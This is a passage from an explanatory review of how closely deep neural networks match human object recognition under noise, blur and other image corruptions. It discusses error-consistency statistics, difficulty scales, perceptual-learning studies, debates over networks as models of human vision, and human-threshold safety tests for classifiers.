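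Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give kappa a more intuitive meaning. In their model, a network copies a person's result (right or wrong) on some pictures and answers the rest independently. If the network and the person have the same accuracy, kappa equals the share of results that the network copied. If their accuracies differ, kappa equals that share multiplied by a factor that depends on both accuracies. In the example, a kappa of 0.26 corresponds to copying 31% of Ana's results.

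The factor is 1 whenever the person gets half the pictures right, whatever the network's accuracy. For comparisons with several networks, Klein and colleagues therefore recommend images that people recognise about half the time. Otherwise a network can get a lower kappa just because it is more accurate than people. Elsewhere they suggest a different target, about 75% accuracy, because it keeps participants motivated and avoids the unstable values near 0 and 100%.

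### How many pictures it takes

Kappa is also imprecise when calculated from few images. Ana's 100 photographs give a 95% confidence interval from about 0.06 to 0.47, using the standard formula for kappa's sampling error. With 1,000 photographs and the same proportions, the interval is 0.20 to 0.33.

Klein and colleagues estimate the uncertainty in kappa by bootstrapping. They resample the trials at random, with repeats allowed, recalculate kappa, and do this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. In their simulations, the interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 trials, roughly as large as the gap between people and networks in the 2021 comparison. With few trials and accuracies near 0 or 100%, kappa also tends to be too low, because some samples contain no errors (or no correct answers) from one of the observers. Klein and colleagues recommend at least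 1,000 trials for each observer, whereas each condition of the 2021 comparison had between 160 and 640 images.

Klein and colleagues then put confidence intervals on the results for all 52 networks in that comparison. People still agreed with one another more than any network agreed with people. The ranking of the networks was less certain, because each network's interval overlapped with its neighbours'. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the original ranking and the resampled ones was 0.88. This means a pair of networks has a 94% chance of keeping its order, not 88% as the paper states, because tau is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. Most swaps are likely to be between networks with similar scores, the ones researchers would most want to tell apart.

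Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by how closely they resemble the brain, uses error consistency calculated from the same human data. A version of CLIP ranked first, but any of the top ten networks could have ranked second.

### Failing on the same picture with different answers

Error consistency treats all wrong answers alike. If Ana calls a blurred cat a dog and the network calls it a bottle, that counts as agreement. Two other measures take into account which wrong answer was given.

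*Misclassification agreement* is also a kappa, but it is calculated on the labels the two observers chose for the pictures they both got wrong. Ana and the network were both wrong on 11 pictures. If they chose the same wrong label for 5 of these (45%), and would match 10% of the time by chance, their misclassification agreement is $(0.45-0.10)/(1-0.10)$, or about 0.39. With only 11 pictures, this figure is very uncertain.

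A confusion matrix is a table of how often an observer gives each answer to pictures of each category. Two matrices can be identical even when the observers fail on different pictures. Suppose Ana and a network each call 10 of 50 cats "dog", with no cat in both sets. Their confusion matrices match, but their kappa is −0.25. Confusion matrices can be compared even if the observers saw different pictures, so we can also compare one person's errors on blurred pictures with their errors on noisy ones.

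### Corruptions on one scale of difficulty

All these measures depend on how hard the images are. Easy images produce few errors to compare, and everybody guesses when an image is too hard to recognize. Different corruptions have no common unit of strength, so Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, put them on one scale according to how much they lower human accuracy.

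They used the human data from 14 of the 17 image sets in the 2021 comparison. For each corruption at each strength, they converted people's accuracies $a$ into log-odds, $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, which spreads out values near 100%. The difficulty score is

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar l_d-\bar l_u}{s_u},$$

where $\bar l_d$ is the average log-odds on the distorted pictures, and $\bar l_u$ and $s_u$ are the average and standard deviation on undistorted ones. With the reported values of 2.14 for the average and 0.28 for the standard deviation, the scale looks like this:

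| Accuracy, if everyone scored the same | Difficulty score |
|---|---|
| 89.5% | 0 |
| 75% | −3.7 |
| 50% | −7.6 |
| 25% | −11.6 |
| 6.25% (chance) | −17.3 |

On this scale, low-pass filtering at strength 5 and high-pass filtering at strength 1 are about equally hard, although the first leaves a blurry picture and the second leaves little more than fine lines.

Xu and colleagues then fitted a mixture of bell curves to all the scores, and four curves fitted best. These define four ranges, which they call reference (about as easy as clean pictures), near, far and extreme. They left the extreme range out when they ranked the networks because people performed at chance there, so there was no meaningful agreement for a network to match. The far range is less clearly defined than the others because few conditions fall into it.

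In the near range, people agreed on which pictures were hard about equally well for every corruption, and they often gave the same wrong answer. In the far range, agreement on the wrong label fell faster than agreement on which pictures were hard. Low contrast was an extreme case, where people agreed strongly on which pictures they failed to recognise but very little on the wrong labels.

### Does difficulty matter more than the kind of corruption?

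Xu and colleagues asked whether people's wrong answers depend more on how hard an image is or on the type of corruption. They compared the confusion matrices of all conditions, using only the errors. Errors were 0.60 standard deviations more similar between two conditions in the same difficulty range than between two in different ranges. They were also more similar between two strengths of the same corruption than between two different corruptions, but only by 0.16 standard deviations.

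This supports their conclusion that difficulty shapes human errors more than the type of corruption does, but part of the effect may come from the method. The measure usually adds half an imaginary error to every possible answer, so that a few chance errors don't count for too much. With 16 answers, that adds 8 imaginary errors per category. If people made only 5 real errors on pictures of cats, most of the errors behind the estimate are imaginary, and any two easy conditions will look alike. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that scarce errors could explain some of the similarity in the near range. In the extreme range, guessing could also make errors look similar.

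They also report that in the far range, where errors are common, conditions with the same corruption tend to cluster. When recognition is very hard, the kind of corruption may therefore matter more than the overall figures suggest.

### Which networks come closest to people

Xu and colleagues tested 31 networks in three groups: convolutional networks, vision transformers, and vision-language models. The vision-language models were versions of CLIP and BLIP, which learned from images paired with text, and didn't include recent multimodal chat models. For each network and condition, the researchers averaged error consistency and misclassification agreement with people, then divided by the agreement between people in the same condition. A score of 1 would mean the network agrees with people as much as people agree with each other.

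Vision-language models were the most consistently close to people over both ranges. The abstract and the introduction contradict each other about the other two groups. The abstract has convolutional networks closer to people than transformers in the near range and transformers closer in the far range, while the introduction has it the other way round. The results support the abstract:

| Range | Closer to people | Further from people |
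|---|---|---|
| Near | Vision-language models, convolutional networks | Vision transformers |
| Far | Vision-language models, vision transformers | Convolutional networks |

Both differences were significant (p < 0.01). In the near range, transformers had higher error consistency with people than convolutional networks did, but only on low-pass filtered pictures. In the far range, convolutional networks' error consistency with people dropped to almost 0 on low-pass filtered pictures and pictures with uniform noise.

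On the combined score, no network agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other. Some networks did approach the human level on misclassification agreement in the near range, so when they and people both failed on a mildly corrupted picture, they often chose the same wrong label. The networks differed from people more in which pictures they failed on.

Differences in accuracy could produce some of the reversal between convolutional networks and transformers. Suppose people and a convolutional network both get 80% right on a mild corruption, while a transformer gets 95%. The transformer's kappa with people can't exceed 0.35, while the convolutional network's could reach 1. On a severe corruption, where people get 50% right, a convolutional network at 10% is limited to 0.20 and a transformer at 40% to 0.80. These accuracies are invented, but Xu and colleagues report that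 transformers were often more accurate than other networks and that convolutional networks broke down under severe corruption. Dividing by human agreement doesn't correct for these limits. Convolutional networks also had very low misclassification agreement in the far range, which the limit on kappa can't explain, so the far-range part of the result is more secure.

The groups also differ in their training data. The convolutional networks and most of the transformers learned from ImageNet, while the CLIP models learned from far larger collections. Xu and colleagues say they can't tell whether design or training makes a network fail like people. Like ordinary convolutional networks, versions of CLIP with a convolutional image encoder were closer to people in the near range than in the far range, which suggests that design has some influence.

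### Confusions that go one way

A confusion matrix also shows the direction of errors. If an observer calls 12% of cats "dog" but only 3% of dogs "cat", the confusion is asymmetric. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* compares such asymmetries in people and networks, mainly using the 2018 data.

Sixteen categories make 120 pairs. *Breadth* is the share of these pairs with any difference between the two directions, and *strength* is the average size of the difference in those pairs. A third number measures asymmetry overall. If $C_0$ is the confusion matrix without the correct answers, and $C_0^{\top}$ is the same matrix with rows and columns swapped, the index is

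$$A=\frac{\lVert C_0-C_0^{\top}\rVert}{\lVert C_0\rVert},$$

where the bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. It is 0 if every confusion is equally common in both directions and about 1.41 if every confusion goes only one way. The cat and dog example alone would give 1.03.

| Observers | Breadth | Strength | Overall index | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.71 | 0.042 | 1.04 | 56% |
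| Three ordinary networks | about 0.45 | 0.12–0.15 | 1.32–1.34 | 50–52% |
| Networks specialised in one distortion | 0.50 | 0.030 | 1.02 | 79% |
| Networks trained on noise mixtures | 0.58 | 0.025 | 1.01 | 78% |

People had weak asymmetries in many pairs, while ordinary networks had strong ones in fewer pairs. This partly reflects the response bias described earlier. The networks' most common wrong answer also changed more across distortions than people's did.

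The two robustness-trained groups in the table matched people on the overall index, but their breadth and strength were both lower. The paper concludes that robustness training makes the total asymmetry human-like without reproducing the human pattern. A larger group of ResNet-50s trained on distorted images was still more asymmetric than people, with an index of 1.21, and was right only 48% of the time.

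People were wrong on 44% of the pictures and the two groups in the table on about 22%, which complicates the comparison. An observer who makes half as many errors will tend to have smaller differences between directions, and fewer pairs with any difference, even if the errors follow the same pattern. The paper also reports how concentrated errors are on the most common wrong category. That figure was 0.18 for people, about 0.15 for both robustness-trained groups and 0.41 to 0.45 for the ordinary networks.

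Breadth also depends heavily on the number of trials. When the researchers cut the pooled human answers down to the number that one person gave, human breadth fell to about 0.33, below that of the ordinary networks. Strength is more reliable. Calculated for each person separately, it was between 0.024 and 0.043, far below that of the ordinary networks, even though fewer trials tend to raise it.

The paper extends the analysis to 15 newer networks from the 2021 comparison. Seven of these, including CLIP, rank among the most human-like on error consistency. Their breadth was 0.50, compared with 0.92 for people. But the human matrices contained about 308 trials per category and each network's contained only 77, so much of that difference may come from the amount of data. Fewer trials also raise the overall index, because a pair with a single error is always completely one-sided. The human data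 are public, so repeating the comparison with 77 human trials per category would show how much of the difference remains.

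## What a match or a mismatch shows about the network

When a network and people fail on the same noisy photographs, it is tempting to conclude that they recognise objects in the same way. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The corruption is equally new to both.
2. Both do the same task under comparable limits.
3. The scores reflect what each observer can do, whatever way the experimenter asks.
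4. Similar behaviour comes from similar processing.

### What each observer has seen before

People may be robust to corrupted images because they have spent a lifetime looking through rain, snow and dusk. If so, the usual comparison would be between a trained observer and an untrained one, since an ordinary ImageNet network has seen mostly clear photographs. Alternatively, human vision may resist noise because of how it is built. In *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks*, Jang and Tong (2025) tested whether adults can still learn to see better through noise.

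In the first experiment, 20 people did 800 training trials over four sessions of about an hour each. As in the 2021 experiment that measured a threshold for every photograph, each picture slowly emerged from noise until the person stopped it and chose a category. People then learned whether they were right. Before and after training, a staircase procedure estimated the SSNR at which the person was right 57% of the time, using 48 other photographs shown for 200 ms each.

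This threshold fell significantly, so people could recognise new photographs in heavier noise than before. During training they also pressed the key earlier and earlier while their accuracy stayed at about 90%, so they weren't just guessing sooner.

People might have learned to ignore the noise or learned what particular objects look like in it. To find out which, Jang and Tong gave 32 new people 400 trials over three sessions, half of them with eight animal categories and half with eight inanimate ones.

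| Training | Threshold for animals | Threshold for inanimate objects |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | Better in 16 of 16 people | No significant change |
| Inanimate objects | No significant change | Better in 13 of 16 people |

Learning to ignore the noise, or getting used to the task, should have helped with both kinds of object. The evidence is stronger for animals, because in the other group the gain on the trained categories was not significantly larger than the gain on the untrained ones (p = 0.099). Response bias may also have affected the results if people could give any of the 16 answers in the final test. Someone who had spent three sessions naming animals might then say "owl" more readily, which would lower the threshold for animals and could hide a general improvement. In the networks, Jang and Tong avoided this problem by considering only answers from the group of categories they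 were testing.

Jang and Tong trained six convolutional networks on the same photographs. The networks started far behind people and improved on both kinds of object, though more on the kind they had trained on. They then repeated the experiment with networks that had first trained in mild noise (SSNR 0.6 to 1) until the networks did about as well as untrained people. Training these networks in heavy noise improved their performance only on the kind of object they trained on, as it had in people.

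Noise training helped VGG-19 with all categories when only its first four layers could change, but mostly with the trained categories when only layers 13 to 19 could change. Jang and Tong infer that people's early visual processing already copes well with noise and that training people on noisy images changed later stages. But they measured no brain activity, so their inference depends on assuming that people and networks learn alike.

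The study also can't show where people's initial robustness came from, because adults can improve with practice even at a largely inborn skill. Training in mild noise was enough to give a network the same initial robustness, so experience is a plausible explanation for people too.

If robustness depends mainly on how many images an observer has seen, young children should be much less robust than adults. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023) conclude in the subtitle of *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* that children are "like small adults but unlike big deep neural networks". That counts against quantity of exposure as the explanation. However, *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood* cites earlier studies in which recognition in noise, clutter and unusual lighting did not reach the adult level until at least the age of ten. Both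 findings can hold if children are robust early and keep improving.

No experiment can make noise equally new to an adult and a network, but experimenters can match their starting levels, as Jang and Tong did, or give both the same practice. The noise-trained VGG-19 beat all 20 people in 2021, but those people had no such training. Training on one corruption can also make a network more robust to another, so it isn't enough to check that the network never saw the test corruption. In Jang and Tong's earlier work, training on blurred pictures also made networks more robust to noise, although they report that training on Gaussian noise barely helped their networks with blur.

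### Time limits and viewing conditions

The usual time limit and mask reduce feedback in the brain but may not remove it. Wichmann and Geirhos argue that feedback doesn't let a system compute anything that a single pass through enough layers couldn't. Running the same layers five times gives the same result as a single pass through five copies of them in sequence, so feedback mainly saves space and energy.

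The time limit is better understood as a limit on how much processing people can do. The nearest equivalent in a network is its number of layers, but nobody knows how many layers correspond to 200 ms.

Limiting viewing time can only make recognition harder for people, so it may help explain why networks beat people on noise, but not why people beat networks on blur. Unlimited viewing, as in Dodge and Karam's experiment, has the opposite effect. Viewing time sometimes seems to matter little, since people's spatial-frequency channels were about equally wide with and without a time limit.

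Even the same photograph doesn't give a person and a network the same input. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, notes that people see sharply and in full colour only near the centre of gaze, while a network may receive every part of the picture equally sharp. He recommends giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or adapting the task to each. An experimenter could, for example, blur the outer parts of the network's pictures. Experiments that make people choose from a fixed list of categories already give them a machine limit.

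Adapting the task can reverse a result, as Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) found in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* when they re-examined an experiment by Ullman and colleagues. Ullman's team had cropped photographs or lowered their resolution until most people could no longer name the object. One more small cut then lowered the share of people who were right by 71 percentage points on average, but lowered the accuracy of computer vision algorithms by only 14 points. The team concluded that people use features that the algorithms lack.

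But they had chosen crops at the edge of what people can recognise. Funke and colleagues searched for crops at the edge of what a network could recognise, and found that its confidence in the right answer dropped by 99 points. The 99 and the 71 are not directly comparable, because one measures a network's confidence and the other a share of people. Still, the network clearly has a sharp drop too, on different crops.

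The same mistake is possible with noise. Suppose an experimenter measures how fast accuracy falls around the noise width at which people are 50% correct. A network that is already performing at chance at that width will seem unaffected by extra noise, even though its accuracy fell steeply at a smaller width.

### What a score leaves out

Firestone borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it does when tested. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats in mid-air than at one in which it rests on a surface. They may seem ignorant only because they control their hands poorly.

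A network's score can mislead in a similar way, because it depends on the rule that converts 1,000 ImageNet labels into 16 categories and on any bias towards "bottle". One check is to change how the network answers and see whether it still differs from people. Jang and Tong did something close to this with a VGG-19 whose first 12 layers were frozen. Those layers had never trained on heavy noise, but retraining the remaining seven markedly improved the network's thresholds for the trained categories. The frozen layers must have been passing on information about noisy objects that the ordinary network didn't use. However, retraining seven layers is a big change that may have added an ability as well as revealing one, so retraining only the last layer would be a cleaner test.

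Experimenters testing a model that accepts text also have to choose how to word the prompt. Shen and colleagues gave CLIP the phrase "a picture of" followed by the name of each ImageNet class, and a different phrase might have produced a different score. For a chat model, the experimenter also has to decide whether to list the 16 categories and how to count a reply such as "the image is too noisy to tell", which the forced-choice task doesn't allow people to give.

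One way to choose a prompt's wording is to try several on a separate set of photographs, fix the best one, and then run the test. This doesn't give the network an unfair advantage, since people get instructions and practice trials, but picking the wording that scores best on the test photographs would. Clean photographs are also a useful control, because if a wording lowers accuracy on those too, the noise isn't the only problem.

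Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, warns against scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do, a bias he calls "anthropofabulation". Testing real people on the same pictures avoids the crudest form of this bias. But experimenters still choose the corruptions, and if they mostly choose ones they can see through themselves, the comparison will favor people.

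### Can different processes produce the same answers?

If the first three premises hold and a network still matches people, the next step is to infer from their similar answers that they process images similarly. This is the most disputed step in the argument.

Funke and colleagues show why high accuracy doesn't establish that a network solves a task as people do. They asked people and a ResNet-50 trained on the task whether a picture contained a closed outline among scattered open lines. People were right 88% of the time and the network over 99%. People are thought to solve this task by following the outline around the whole picture. The network's accuracy fell almost to chance when the lines changed thickness or colour, which suggests that it had not learned to do the same.

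The researchers then trained BagNet-33, a network that processes only patches of 33 × 33 pixels and so can't follow an outline. It still reached close to 90% accuracy, largely by detecting the loose end of a short line, which in these pictures indicated an open outline. The ResNet-50 didn't seem to depend on that clue, because it could classify new pictures that BagNet-33 couldn't. So there are probably at least two ways to do the task besides the one people are expected to use, and accuracy on the original pictures doesn't show which one a network uses.

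In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers et al. (2022) raise this doubt about the whole field. They question whether a network that predicts human responses or brain activity well must share a mechanism with people. Suppose people recognise noisy objects by their outline, while a network relies on large patches of colour. Small objects will be harder for both to recognise than large ones, so their thresholds will correlate across photographs even though they use different features. A shared difficulty like this could partly explain the noise-trained VGG-19's correlation with human thresholds. To test this, an experimenter would have to vary one property at a time, for example by keeping objects the same size and changing only their outlines.

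Defenders of networks mostly accept that the models are imperfect but deny that this is a reason to abandon them. Thompson argued in 2021 that the ways networks deviate from people are useful for refining the models. She still considers them the best models of human object recognition, and she cites the 2021 brain scans as evidence that noise training brings a network's internal processing, as well as its answers, closer to a human's. The maps of which pixels mattered to the network are less reliable evidence because, as she notes, several researchers doubt that the mapping methods are valid.

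Wichmann and Geirhos find the enthusiasm and the disappointment understandable, and think clearer goals would settle part of the dispute. They distinguish statistical models, which only have to predict people's responses, from mechanistic models, which also have to explain what causes them. In their view, networks are the best predictors so far of object recognition on standard photographs but explain little, because nobody can yet describe in understandable terms what their millions of connections do. In 2023 they judged networks promising but "not yet adequate" as models of human object recognition, and stressed that this judgment applied only to the networks of the time.

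This seems right, but it doesn't fully answer Bowers and colleagues. A purely statistical model is useful only if it predicts well, and if its predictions depend on something like object size, they may fail once an experimenter holds size constant. So even someone who cares only about prediction has a reason to run the controlled experiments.

### When a mismatch tells us more than a match

A mismatch is usually stronger evidence than a match, because two different processes can easily give the same answers, while one process under the same conditions should not give very different ones. How much stronger depends on the experiment, as some invented probabilities show. In each row, the starting probability that the network and people share the relevant processing is 50%.

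| Experiment | Chance of a match if they share it | Chance of a match if they don't | Belief after a match | Belief after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair, and easy to match on | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Fair, and hard to match on | 90% | 5% | 95% | 10% |
| Unfair conditions | 50% | 30% | 63% | 42% |

The first row is the common case. Average accuracy in noise is easy to match, so a match raises our belief in shared processing by only 10 points, while a mismatch lowers it by 30. In the second row, a match is slightly more informative because it would be very unlikely without shared processing. Agreement on which pictures are hard, and on the wrong answers to them, is closer to this case. In the third row, the conditions often produce a mismatch even when the processing is the same, so neither result changes our belief much.

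Wichmann and Geirhos describe a mismatch involving two sets of pictures. The first would combine adversarial images with objects seen from slightly odd angles, which people recognise easily and networks could get entirely wrong. The second would contain ordinary distorted pictures that people consistently get wrong and networks get right. If each observer fails where the other succeeds, general weakness can't explain the mismatch. The experimenter would have to confirm the second set with new people, since some of the first group's errors will have been due to chance, and would also need to test different kinds of network.

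The seriousness of a mismatch also depends on how much people differ from one another. Firestone mentions a photograph of a dress that looked black and blue to some people and white and gold to others, yet nobody concluded that the two groups had fundamentally different brains. Studies of error consistency therefore compare the agreement between networks and people with the agreement among people.

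A mismatch is weak evidence about what networks in general can do. In 2018, Kim and colleagues found that small networks, with up to six layers, struggled to learn whether two shapes were the same or different. They suggested that feedback was probably important for such tasks. Funke and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50, which has no feedback, and it did well after 28,000 examples, far fewer than the million in the earlier study. One success shows that a kind of network can do a task, but a failure may be due to the particular network or its training. Similarly, people did better than the networks tested on noisy images in 2018, but other networks had overturned that lead by 2021.

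### A model of sight or a dependable classifier

*Can you hear me now?* (2020) distinguishes comparisons that set a benchmark for human-level performance from those that test which aspects of perception machines share with us. The same result can be a success for one purpose and a failure for the other. An engineer would welcome a network that recognizes pictures through noise no person can see through, but that network is wrong as a model of human vision, which should fail where people fail.

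For some uses, it is better if a network and a person fail on different images. Suppose a doctor and a network each misread 10% of scans. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of scans. With an error consistency of 0.5, both are wrong on 5.5%, and if their errors are identical, both are wrong on 10%. Disagreement only helps if someone can then work out who is right, but a network that makes exactly the same errors as the doctor adds nothing as a second opinion. But a driver may find it easier to supervise a car whose cameras fail in conditions that the driver also finds difficult.

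Engineers can still use human thresholds as a minimum. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a test that a computer can run. They showed about 2,000 people photographs for 200 ms and asked whether each contained a car. The photographs had one of eight corruptions, such as frost, blur or noise, at strengths covering the whole 0-to-1 scale of visual loss. For each corruption, they estimated the visual loss at which people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the original pictures. This threshold was 0.84 for frost.

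If $t$ is that limit, the first requirement is

$$\text{accuracy on pictures with visual loss up to } t\ \ \geq\ \ \text{accuracy on the originals}.$$

The second requirement is consistency. Within the range where people keep giving the same answer (up to 0.91 for frost), the network should keep its answers as often as it does when the corruption is barely visible. This test doesn't require labeled images, so engineers can run it on new camera footage.

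None of the 13 networks that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. Some clearly fell short, including one whose accuracy dropped from 99.4% to 91.3% on low-contrast pictures that people could still handle. Other failures mean little. A ResNet-50's accuracy went from 99.5% to 99.1% in Gaussian noise, with a standard error of 0.6 points on the difference. To pass, a network had to show with 95% confidence that its accuracy had not dropped at all, so one with no true drop would fail about 95% of the time. A better test would allow a small drop, say one point, and check whether the network stays within it.

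A useless network that never answers "car" satisfies both definitions, because its answers and accuracy never change. The car photographs that Hu and colleagues drew on make up about 1% of ImageNet, so on a test set with the same mix this network would be right about 99% of the time. A safety requirement should therefore also set a minimum hit rate and a maximum false-alarm rate.

The human limit is the point where a drop in people's accuracy becomes statistically significant, so testing more people would reveal smaller drops and lower the limit, making the requirement easier to meet. Defining the limit by a fixed drop in accuracy would avoid this. The limit also depends on the pictures. For frost, it was 0.84 on ImageNet photographs but 0.61 on the tiny, blurry pictures in CIFAR-10, so a carmaker would have to test people on footage from its own cameras. Drivers can also usually look at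 the road for longer than 200 ms, so limits measured with such brief glimpses probably understate what a driver could manage.
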